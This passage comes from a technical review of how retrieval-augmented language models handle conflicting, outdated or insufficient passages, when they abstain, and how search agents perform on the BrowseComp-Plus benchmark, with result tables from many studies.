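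The next table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning, gave a suitable kind of answer with an ordinary prompt and with one that named the type of conflict.

| Search results | Questions | A suitable answer | Ordinary prompt | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 161 | States the answer directly | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Give compatible partial answers | 115 | Combines them | 83.3% | 94.7% |
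| Give conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Presents the debate neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Include outdated or false information | 67 | Gives the current, reliable answer | 74.2% | 80.3% |

The model most often failed by presenting one side of a debate as the answer. It sometimes also failed by expressing doubt when the sources agreed.

Differences between readers were modest. With the ordinary prompt, the share of suitable answers ranged from 59.4% for Gemma 3 27B to 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. Reasoning added less than 3 points. When the prompt named the conflict, all the readers scored between 87.6% and 90.6%. Even the weakest reader could write the right kind of answer but had trouble recognizing which kind the question needed. The five models asked to name the type of conflict were right only 53% to 65% of the time.

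### Outdated facts

A reader that understands dates can resolve many conflicts between old and new information, but a wrong date can mislead it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this with Qwen3 models on tasks such as booking a meeting room. In that task, the prompt contained the correct room from an authoritative source, such as a calendar, and an outdated note that named another room. The table shows how often the model acted on the note, which looked more current at each higher level.

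| Reader | Plain outdated note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

The largest model never followed the plain note but always followed the most convincing one. In a separate experiment that varied one feature at a time, dating the note later than the current value increased reliance on it by 56 points for the 8B model and 26 points for the 0.6B model. The larger models read the dates correctly, and using the newer item was reasonable, but they failed because its date was false.

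Handling a long series of updates is a different problem, and stronger models do better at it. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models on recalling a value after many conflicting updates. The reasoning models o1 and o3 stayed almost perfectly accurate, while the accuracy of some small models fell to 2%. Larger models did better, but a longer input limit made no difference.

Passages can also fail to correct a model's outdated knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least able to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted failure to change the answer better than its popularity did. This is a problem for retrieval because models most need new text for changing facts. Still, in Kale's test on changed facts,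 readers that found the current answer usually used it.

### Do stronger readers resolve conflicts better?

Larger models are less affected by false statements in the simplest tests. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a false sentence raises the score a model gives to the false answer. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the increase fell from 9.69 for the model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 for the one with 13 billion. The paper's fitted curve implies that ten times as many parameters cut the effect by a little more than half. But these models had no post-training, and the experiment measured scores for single tokens, not answers.

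FaithEval, a test by Ming and colleagues, also shows this resistance. Some of its passages contradict common knowledge, for instance by stating that wood is magnetic, and a model earns credit on them only by following the passage (*aiXamine*, 2025). *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists these scores for several model families.

| Family | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
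|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (mini, medium) | 75.7% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 68.5% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B, 27B) | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Command R (R, R+) | 69.3% | 73.6% |
| OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo) | 57.1% | 41.2% |

In four of the six families, the stronger model followed the false passage less often. FaithEval counts this as a failure, while a test of correctness would usually count it as a success. It is a weakness in a system that must answer from a company's own documents, because the stronger model may replace an unusual but valid rule with common knowledge.

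The advantage shrinks when the falsehood is plausible. Luo and colleagues also tested their five current models on FaithEval's passages, and the models accepted these less often than any other false texts they were given. The same models accepted most of the better-disguised errors about facts they knew. Jeripity Venkata cites a similar result from *Task Matters*, in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it had to answer from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a document supported a plausible wrong answer.

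Strong readers often fail to use knowledge that would let them reject such errors. Pham Van and Tran asked each model questions it could answer alone, but gave it false facts and allowed it to use its own knowledge. Qwen3.5-35B answered correctly only 8% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 12%, though Llama usually declined to answer instead of repeating the error.

Each model then wrote notes on the supplied facts from its own knowledge before answering, and a small trained model estimated how reliable each note was. With this method, Qwen answered 67% of the same kind of questions correctly and Llama 32%. The stronger reader had far more correct knowledge to draw on, but it needed a separate step to use that knowledge in its answers.

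## When the passages do not contain the answer

A search can also return passages that are true but leave out the fact needed to answer the question. The reader may still be able to answer from memory alone or by combining memory with the passages. Otherwise it should abstain. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers abstain in such cases and concluded that the large models of 2024 used good passages well but often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained.

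### What counts as enough information

They define the retrieved text (the context) as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context says only that Ali lives in Paris. This context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient, because nobody can take a train from Texas to France.

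Another of their examples needs two steps of inference. The context establishes Bob's birthplace if it states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, but not if it states only that his mother was born there.

Pandey chose oracle passages by searching for the words of the answer. That method would get two of these examples wrong, because the sufficient text about Ali doesn't contain the word "France" and the insufficient text about Bob's mother contains "New York". Relevance is too weak a test, since all of these texts are on the right subject. To test for entailment, the experimenter checks whether a text supports one particular answer, and so must already know that answer. Sufficiency depends only on the question and the text, so a working system can check it before answering. However, a passage that supports a false answer also counts as sufficient.

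To label contexts automatically, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one worked example and instructions based on the definition. They compared this rater and three alternatives with human labels on 115 cases chosen to be difficult. Precision is the share of contexts labeled sufficient that were sufficient, and recall is the share of sufficient contexts that the method labeled sufficient.

| Method | Needs the accepted answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
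|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter grading model | No | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| Search for the answer's words | Yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

None of the 115 cases came from MuSiQue or HotpotQA, two of the three tests that Joren and colleagues then analyzed with the rater, so it may be less accurate on those two. It judged 55% of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient, although MuSiQue's makers consider these questions answerable from the supplied text. Cutting the contexts to 6,000 tokens does not explain this, because a limit of 10,000 gave almost the same share. The rater may have overlooked some of the longer chains of facts.

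### The readers of 2024

The third test was FreshQA, which pairs questions about current facts with links to web pages that support the answers. The table shows the share of answers that a grading model judged correct, split by whether the rater labeled the context sufficient.

| Reader | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
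|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 41.2% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 44.1% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 33.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

Gemma 2, the smallest of the four, often failed even with sufficient context. It did almost as well as the others on HotpotQA, where the contexts were shorter, so long inputs probably caused many of its failures. Mistral 7B, which is even smaller, answered 29% of all the MuSiQue questions correctly when given passages, abstained on 12% and got 59% wrong.

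The answers that were not correct were either wrong or abstentions. The 115 human-labeled cases show the split without relying on the rater.

| Reader | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
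| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

These figures support only part of the conclusion about large models. With insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude gave wrong answers more than a third of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 15% of the time. All three abstained in at least half the cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, gave wrong answers about half as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only 52 cases had insufficient context, so the percentages are rough. On the three larger tests, wrong answers generally outnumbered abstentions, especially when a question needed several facts.

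### Right answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues report that the large models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, which is close to the range in the first table of results. They think most of these answers came from parametric knowledge, but some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without passages.

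Luck accounts for some of those correct answers, because a guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. If a question is ambiguous, the reader may happen to pick the intended meaning. The rater or the grading model also made some mistakes.

Some questions can be answered only by combining a passage with a fact the model learned in training. One example is the question of which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to supply the role itself.

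A reader with more knowledge can therefore make better use of an incomplete passage. On HotpotQA, where Gemma 2 could handle the length of the input, the choice of reader mattered more when retrieval had failed. GPT-4o led Gemma 2 by 8 points when the context was sufficient and by 22 points when it was insufficient.

### Choosing when to answer

Because of these correct answers, a system should not always abstain when the context is insufficient. By the figures above, GPT-4o answered about 71 of every 100 MuSiQue questions correctly, and the rater considered the context insufficient for 34 of those 71. Always abstaining in such cases would lose almost half of the correct answers.

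Joren and colleagues instead combined the label with the model's confidence. They estimated the probability that an answer is wrong as

*P*(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*x*)))

where *c* is the model's own estimate that its answer is correct, and *x* is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not. They fitted the three weights to examples. The system abstains when the estimated probability of error exceeds a threshold, which the operator can set low for medical questions and higher where mistakes matter less.

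They used FLAMe for the label, which is cheaper to run than Gemini 1.5 Pro. To measure the confidence of open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge repeatedly whether the answers were correct. That would have been too expensive with commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, the share of correct answers among the questions answered was 2–10% higher with the method than with confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions it rated safest. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same test, the gain exceeded 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, the sufficiency label did not help Gemma 2, and the label's fitted weight was zero.

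### Does retrieval discourage abstention?

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given passages. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. They suggest that any added context may make a model more confident.

There are simpler explanations. These rates seem to cover all questions, including those that the passages answered, and a reader should abstain less on those. The main prompt for questions with passages called for an answer ending in "The answer is:" and never mentioned declining. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where many answers change over time, so declining without a search was reasonable. Claude's 52% is also hard to reconcile with its scores, because with retrieval it answered more than half of the questions correctly on all three tests.

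Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, separated answerable from unanswerable questions and found the opposite. They used a wiki about the video game Minecraft as it stood at the end of March 2025. It contained the answers to 700 of their questions, while another 300 were about features that the wiki documented only later. One of these 300 questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so a reader should respond that it lacks the information.

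Across 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, adding five passages raised the average abstention rate on the unanswerable questions from 17.1% to 56.4% and accuracy on the answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%. Retrieval may have increased abstention because a list of the known kinds of armor, for example, makes it easier to tell that copper is missing.

When the models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, abstention fell to 46.4% and accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Each search can bring in more passages that seem to answer the question but don't. Thakur and colleagues caution that their experiment does not isolate the cause, because the prompts changed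 along with the passages.

### Do stronger readers abstain better?

In the same experiment, readers that answered more questions correctly were not reliably better at abstaining. The table shows results with five passages and extended reasoning turned off where the model allows it.

| Reader | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: accuracy | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0% | 77.2% | 36.0% |
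| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 76.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.6% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.6% | 72.9% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 99.4% | 72.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 97.4% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97.3% | 60.1% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 56.8% | 87.7% |

Among the 20 open models, accuracy rose with size (a rank correlation of 0.60), but abstention did not (a correlation of −0.24, within the range of chance). Newer models were no better at abstaining than older ones. Extended reasoning raised the abstention rate of Qwen3 8B from 35.0% to 63.4% but lowered that of Gemma 4 31B from 83.3% to 65.0%.

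Which of these readers is best depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, Qwen3.5 27B beats GPT-5 mini when nearly every question is answerable, but GPT-5 mini is better once about 13% are unanswerable.

The low figures for some Qwen models depend partly on the scoring. These models often replied that the item in the question did not exist, and Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the reader had no basis for the claim. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would give 0 points. The true figure is 4. Other researchers might count such denials as abstentions, since the grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treat pointing out a problem with the question as a form of abstention. When Thakur and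 colleagues rescored the denials this way, the effect of retrieval remained, but their findings on release dates and extended reasoning changed.

Their test covers one game and none of the largest commercial models, but Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *RefusalBench* with different material. They made answerable questions unanswerable by removing a fact, adding a contradiction or introducing some other defect, and tested more than 30 models. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single document, refusing correctly in 73.0% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best with several documents, at 47.4%. They found that neither size nor extended reasoning improved refusal.

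Those scores understate how often the models noticed a problem, because a refusal counted only if the model also chose the right reason from six. On the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. *AbstentionBench* (2025) likewise found that larger models were no better at abstaining across 20 datasets. On questions about events after a model's training, models that answered more accurately were worse at abstaining.

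Weak readers can also abstain too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), small models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to decline to answer even when the passages contained the evidence.

Small models can reliably decline to answer when the prompt makes that option clear. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and required them to label each reply as an answer or an abstention. When explicitly told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer.

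That instruction worked much less well against false passages. When Setiawan altered one passage to support a wrong answer, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Such a context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so a reader that checks only for sufficiency will accept it. Abstaining whenever the answer conflicted with the model's confident closed-book answer reduced the share of questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but also eliminated many correct answers.

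Training can make a reader more cautious, but so far it has mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to abstain. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the Qwen2.5 model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. After this training, the model abstained on about 2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 12%, and its accuracy fell from 28.8% to 23%.

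### How often current models guess without passages

The most recent figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis that measures models' factual knowledge and whether they decline to answer when they lack it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools and therefore without retrieved passages. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* explains that the "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that always guesses scores 100%, and one that declines every question it would get wrong scores 0%.

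The same article gives rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, so leading models can differ greatly in how readily they guess.

A model that knows little can still reach a low rate by declining to answer almost every time it does not know, so a low rate alone does not show that a model is strong. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. But a strong model can guess less without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no drop in correct answers.

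These rates poorly predict how often the same models abstain when given passages. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 6.0% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and on 83.3% with it. GPT-5 mini abstained more often than Gemma without retrieval (43.0%) but less often with it (70.3%).

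## Search agents on a fixed corpus: BrowseComp-Plus

A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides when to stop. If the passages it finds lack the answer, it can search again instead of guessing or abstaining. Because the agent's queries determine which passages it reads, a higher score may reflect better searching, better reading or both.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that helps to separate the effect of the retriever from that of the language model. All agents search the same collection of documents, and the experimenter can swap retrievers. Labels identify the documents that each question requires, so the experimenter can also skip the search and give those documents directly to the model.

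### How the test works

The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One asks for a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Each clue fits many publications or people, so an agent has to find candidates and check them against the other clues.

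BrowseComp has no documents of its own. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and told it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the text that supported each clue and, when the support was weak, looked for other pages. This left 830 questions with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, of which 2.9 contain the answer itself.

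To collect distractors, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them. The collection has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words each. In the main experiment, each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of the five highest-ranked documents. They caution that o3's role may have biased the evidence toward pages that o3 finds easily.

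### Accuracy with each retriever

The next table shows results for models from 2025, with gpt-oss-120B at its highest reasoning setting. The scores without search come from a closed-book test that Chen and colleagues added in the 2026 version of the paper. The last three columns compare the two retrievers, BM25 and the embedding-based Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Agent | No search | BM25 | Embeddings | Oracle documents | Gain in points | Ratio | Share of errors removed |
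|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | – | 14.2 | 1.3 | 32% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | – | 14.2 | 1.3 | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% | – | 14.2 | 1.5 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% | – | 22.4 | 2.6 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | – | 20.6 | 2.3 | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% | 20.8 | 2.4 | 24% |
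| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 15.5% | 33.0% | – | 17.5 | 2.1 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | – | 9.6 | 1.5 | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% | 6.9 | 3.0 | 7% |

Which agent benefits most from the better retriever depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 gains the most points, Qwen3-32B improves by the highest ratio, and GPT-5 cuts its errors by the largest share. According to *SAGE* (2026), a study of retrieval for research agents, the results suggest that stronger agents such as GPT-5 and o3 are less sensitive to the choice of retriever than weaker ones such as Qwen3-32B. That is true of the ratio, but GPT-5 gains twice as many points as Qwen3-32B.

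The gain in points is largest for mid-strength agents, probably for two reasons. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, so it had little opportunity to benefit from better results. GPT-5 searched more than 20 times and could make up for some of BM25's failures by searching again.

Stronger agents gained far more from search. Compared with no search, the embedding retriever added 44 points for GPT-5, 32 for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Qwen3-32B. Unlike on PopQA, most models here can answer almost none of the questions without search, so the gain depends on how well they search and read. GPT-5 and o3 are exceptions, and Chen and colleagues suspect that these two models' training included BrowseComp questions.

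### Searching or reading?

GPT-4.1 scored 25 points higher than Qwen3-32B when both searched with embeddings, but only 10 points higher when both received the oracle documents. Qwen3-32B failed on 50 questions (6%) because those documents did not fit into its input. If it had answered these correctly, the 10-point gap would have been about 4 points.

Gaps in points naturally shrink as scores approach 100%, so a ratio is a useful check. Let *f* be the fraction of a model's oracle accuracy that remains when it has to search:

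accuracy with search = oracle accuracy × *f*

*f* is 35.4/93.5, or 0.38, for GPT-4.1 and 10.4/83.3, or 0.12, for Qwen3-32B. If Qwen3-32B had searched as well as GPT-4.1, it would have scored about 0.833 × 0.38 ≈ 32%, 4 points behind GPT-4.1. By this estimate, searching accounts for 21 points of the 25-point gap. The estimate doesn't account for answers from memory, and it includes the harm from cutting documents to 512 tokens as part of searching.

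Newer models show the same pattern. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 64.7% with the embedding retriever, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, scored 38.6%. Qwen3.6 scored 93.9% with oracle documents, so another model given those documents could beat it by only about 6 points. Most of DeepSeek's 26-point lead must therefore come from searching.

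Reading matters relatively more when two agents search about equally well. In the same tests, gpt-oss-120B led gpt-oss-20B by 5 points with search and by 4 with oracle documents. In the original experiment, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B each found about half of the evidence documents, but gpt-oss-120B scored 7 points higher.

The choice of reader also matters more when the evidence is harder to read. Lu and colleagues translated the documents into other languages and left the questions in English. When models were given the oracle documents, all in one language for each question, gpt-oss-20B fell from 90.4% to 77.6% and gpt-oss-120B from 94.7% to 85.3%, which widened the gap between them from 4 points to 8. The drops were larger when models had to search for the documents with the embedding retriever, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 22 points and Qwen3.6 lost 21.

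An agent that finds the right document may still miss the answer, because for 13.5% of the questions the answer does not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contains it. Chen and colleagues therefore gave two agents a tool that opens a whole document. GPT-4.1 opened 1.85 documents per question, and its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The weaker agent, Qwen3-32B, improved only from 10.4% to 11.7% because it seldom used the tool, opening 0.27 documents per question.

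### More reasoning, more searches

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have three reasoning settings, so experimenters can change how long an agent reasons without changing its weights. The table shows Chen and colleagues' results. The search counts and the shares of evidence documents found are for the embedding retriever.

| Model | Reasoning | Searches per question | Evidence found | Accuracy, embeddings | Accuracy, BM25 |
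|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Low | 1.9 | 17.4% | 13.4% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Medium | 13.6 | 41.3% | 29.9% | 16.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | High | 23.9 | 49.3% | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Low | 2.2 | 22.5% | 24.9% | 9.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Medium | 9.6 | 43.5% | 37.6% | 23.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | High | 18.4 | 52.6% | 42.9% | 28.7% |

With high reasoning, the 20B model scored 10 points higher than the 120B model with low reasoning, but it did not beat the 120B model with medium reasoning. Longer reasoning can also improve reading, but the amount of evidence the 20B model found grew almost in proportion to its accuracy, which suggests that searching explains most of the improvement.

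Returns diminish quickly. For the 20B model, going from low to medium added 12 searches and 16.5 points, and going from medium to high added 10 searches and 4.7 points. Lu and colleagues repeated this test and found nearly the same pattern, with scores of 15.2% at low, 32.9% at medium and 36.0% at high.

More searching can make up for a worse retriever. The 20B model scored higher with BM25 and high reasoning than with embeddings and low reasoning, but it searched about 14 times as often. The better retriever still helped at high reasoning. Embeddings added 13.5 points there, compared with 9.3 at low reasoning, although the ratio of the embeddings score to the BM25 score fell from 3.3 to 1.6.

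### What the agents search for

An agent's choice of queries can matter more than the number of results it receives. When Chen and colleagues searched with the full question, the top 100 BM25 results contained only 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 instead split the question into smaller ones and followed up on what it found. Its 23 BM25 searches returned at most about 116 documents per question, and these included 61.7% of the evidence.

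Agents also differ in what they do when a guess fails. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) compares GPT-5.5, which scored 83.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, with Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 69.8%. The paper gives the example of a search for a cozy ramen shop near Tokyo station that has a red lantern outside. Either agent might first try Ichiran, a well-known chain. If nothing confirms that guess, GPT-5.5 tends to return to the original clues, while Opus 4.7 often keeps searching for Ichiran. Hsu and colleagues based this description on cases in which GPT-5.5 did better, so they do not show how much of the gap in scores the behavior explains.

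An agent can search more often and still see less of the evidence. In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched 32 times per question and GPT-5.5 searched 14 times. Each search could return up to 1,000 documents, and both agents' searches returned about 94% of the evidence. Beyond the top five results, however, the agents saw only the excerpts they chose to look at. GPT-5.5 saw excerpts from 74% of the evidence documents and Haiku from 58%, and Haiku's accuracy was 28 points lower.

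Some agents adapt their queries to the quality of the results. *DeepStress* reports that GPT-based agents more often named a particular source or website in a query when they received untrustworthy documents. These findings are exploratory.

An agent's written reasoning can improve its search queries. When Lu and colleagues added gpt-oss-20B's current reasoning to each query sent to the embedding retriever, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.1% without an increase in the number of searches.

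Query style may also determine which retriever works better. On *SAGE*'s own task, BM25 beat embedding retrievers. The paper attributes this partly to its agents writing keyword-like queries, while agents on BrowseComp-Plus wrote more natural sentences, which suit embeddings.

### Do current agents still need the better retriever?

Newer agents still score much higher with embeddings than with BM25 when the rest of the setup is the same. In Lu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1% with BM25 and 64.7% with embeddings. On the public BrowseComp-Plus leaderboard, hosted by the retrieval software project Tevatron, GLM-4.7 scored 33.3% with BM25 and 50.2% with embeddings.

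Hsu and colleagues argue that such comparisons underrate BM25 because its usual settings suit short texts. BM25's *k*₁ setting controls how much a document's score rises when it repeats a query word. At the default of 0.9, ten occurrences in a document of average length count 1.7 times as much as one. They raised *k*₁ to 25, at which ten occurrences count 7.4 times as much as one. In a document of several thousand words, a single mention may be incidental, while repeated mentions suggest that the document is about the subject. They also strengthened BM25's correction for document length.

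On 100 questions, the new settings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. On the full test, GPT-5 scored 74.6% with the tuned BM25, compared with 58.3% in the original BM25 run and 73.0% in the original run with embeddings. Hsu and colleagues graded all three with the same model, so the original scores differ slightly from those in the first table.

This does not show that a strong agent doesn't need embeddings. Hsu and colleagues also gave the agent tools for browsing further down the results and opening documents, which the original agents lacked. They did not test the embedding retriever with these tools, so its results might have improved just as much.

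A later result suggests that embeddings still help. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with an embedding retriever designed for agents' queries. The model scored between 84.7% and 94.9%, depending on the software that ran its searches, compared with 73.3% in Hsu and colleagues' full test with the tuned BM25. Other settings also differed, so the retriever may not explain the whole gap.

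The highest score, 94.9%, is slightly above what GPT-4.1 achieved in 2025 when given all the evidence. Vuong and colleagues reached it with software that searches longer passages but shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each. The agent can request the surrounding text, and the software does not repeat snippets.

An agent can also search files without a retriever. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the documents with shell commands such as grep, which finds every line containing a given string. It scored 80.0%, compared with 69.0% with the embedding retriever. The shell agent answered 176 questions that the retriever version missed. In 59 of these, the retriever version failed even though it had retrieved every document labeled as containing the answer. Shell commands let the agent look up exact words within a document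 and read only the lines around them.

A reranker can also improve the results. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding an 8-billion-parameter reranker raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 47.1%, above that of gpt-oss-120B without a reranker. Mixedbread, a search company, reports on the leaderboard that its own retriever adds 5.3 points over Qwen3-Embedding-8B for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for GPT-5. Mixedbread ran these tests itself, so they are only weak evidence that better retrieval helps the weaker agent more.

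### Small agents trained to search

Training on standard questions does not prepare a small model for this test. Search-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to search, scored 10.4% with embeddings, the same as Qwen3-32B without such training. *MetaRAG* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search on standard question-answering datasets, and its best agent scored 3.5% with BM25. In *CAFE* (2026), a similar approach raised the same model from 4.4% to 7.7%. Standard questions usually take only one or two searches, so these models get little practice at long searches.

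Models trained on long searches do much better. Tongyi-DeepResearch, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, scored 44.5% with embeddings on the leaderboard in September 2025, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. OpenResearcher, another 30-billion-parameter model, scored 60.9% in a result submitted by its developers. Vuong and colleagues support that figure, having measured 62.4% with their own software. The developers of SearchAgent-Zero, an 8-billion-parameter model, report 38.0%, but none of the other tests discussed here included it.

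Changing the retriever and the software helped Tongyi-DeepResearch even more than it helped GPT-5.4. With Vuong and colleagues' full system, this small agent scored 80.1%, while GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored 70.1% with basic tools in the original test. Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 4.6% without search, 62.6% with the embedding retriever alone, 70.8% once it received reranked snippets and 80.1% once it could also expand them.

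Stronger agents still score higher when all agents use the same tools, but specialized training may no longer be the best way to improve a small one. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model from 2026, scored 87.1% with the same software, 7 points above Tongyi-DeepResearch and 8 below GPT-5.4. It also searched only 5 times per question, compared with about 20 for Tongyi-DeepResearch.

### Larger collections

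A collection of 100,000 documents built around the questions is far easier to search than the web. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google, 10 points less than with the fixed collection and the embedding retriever. Vuong and colleagues therefore also tested their three agents on two much larger collections, using questions derived from BrowseComp.

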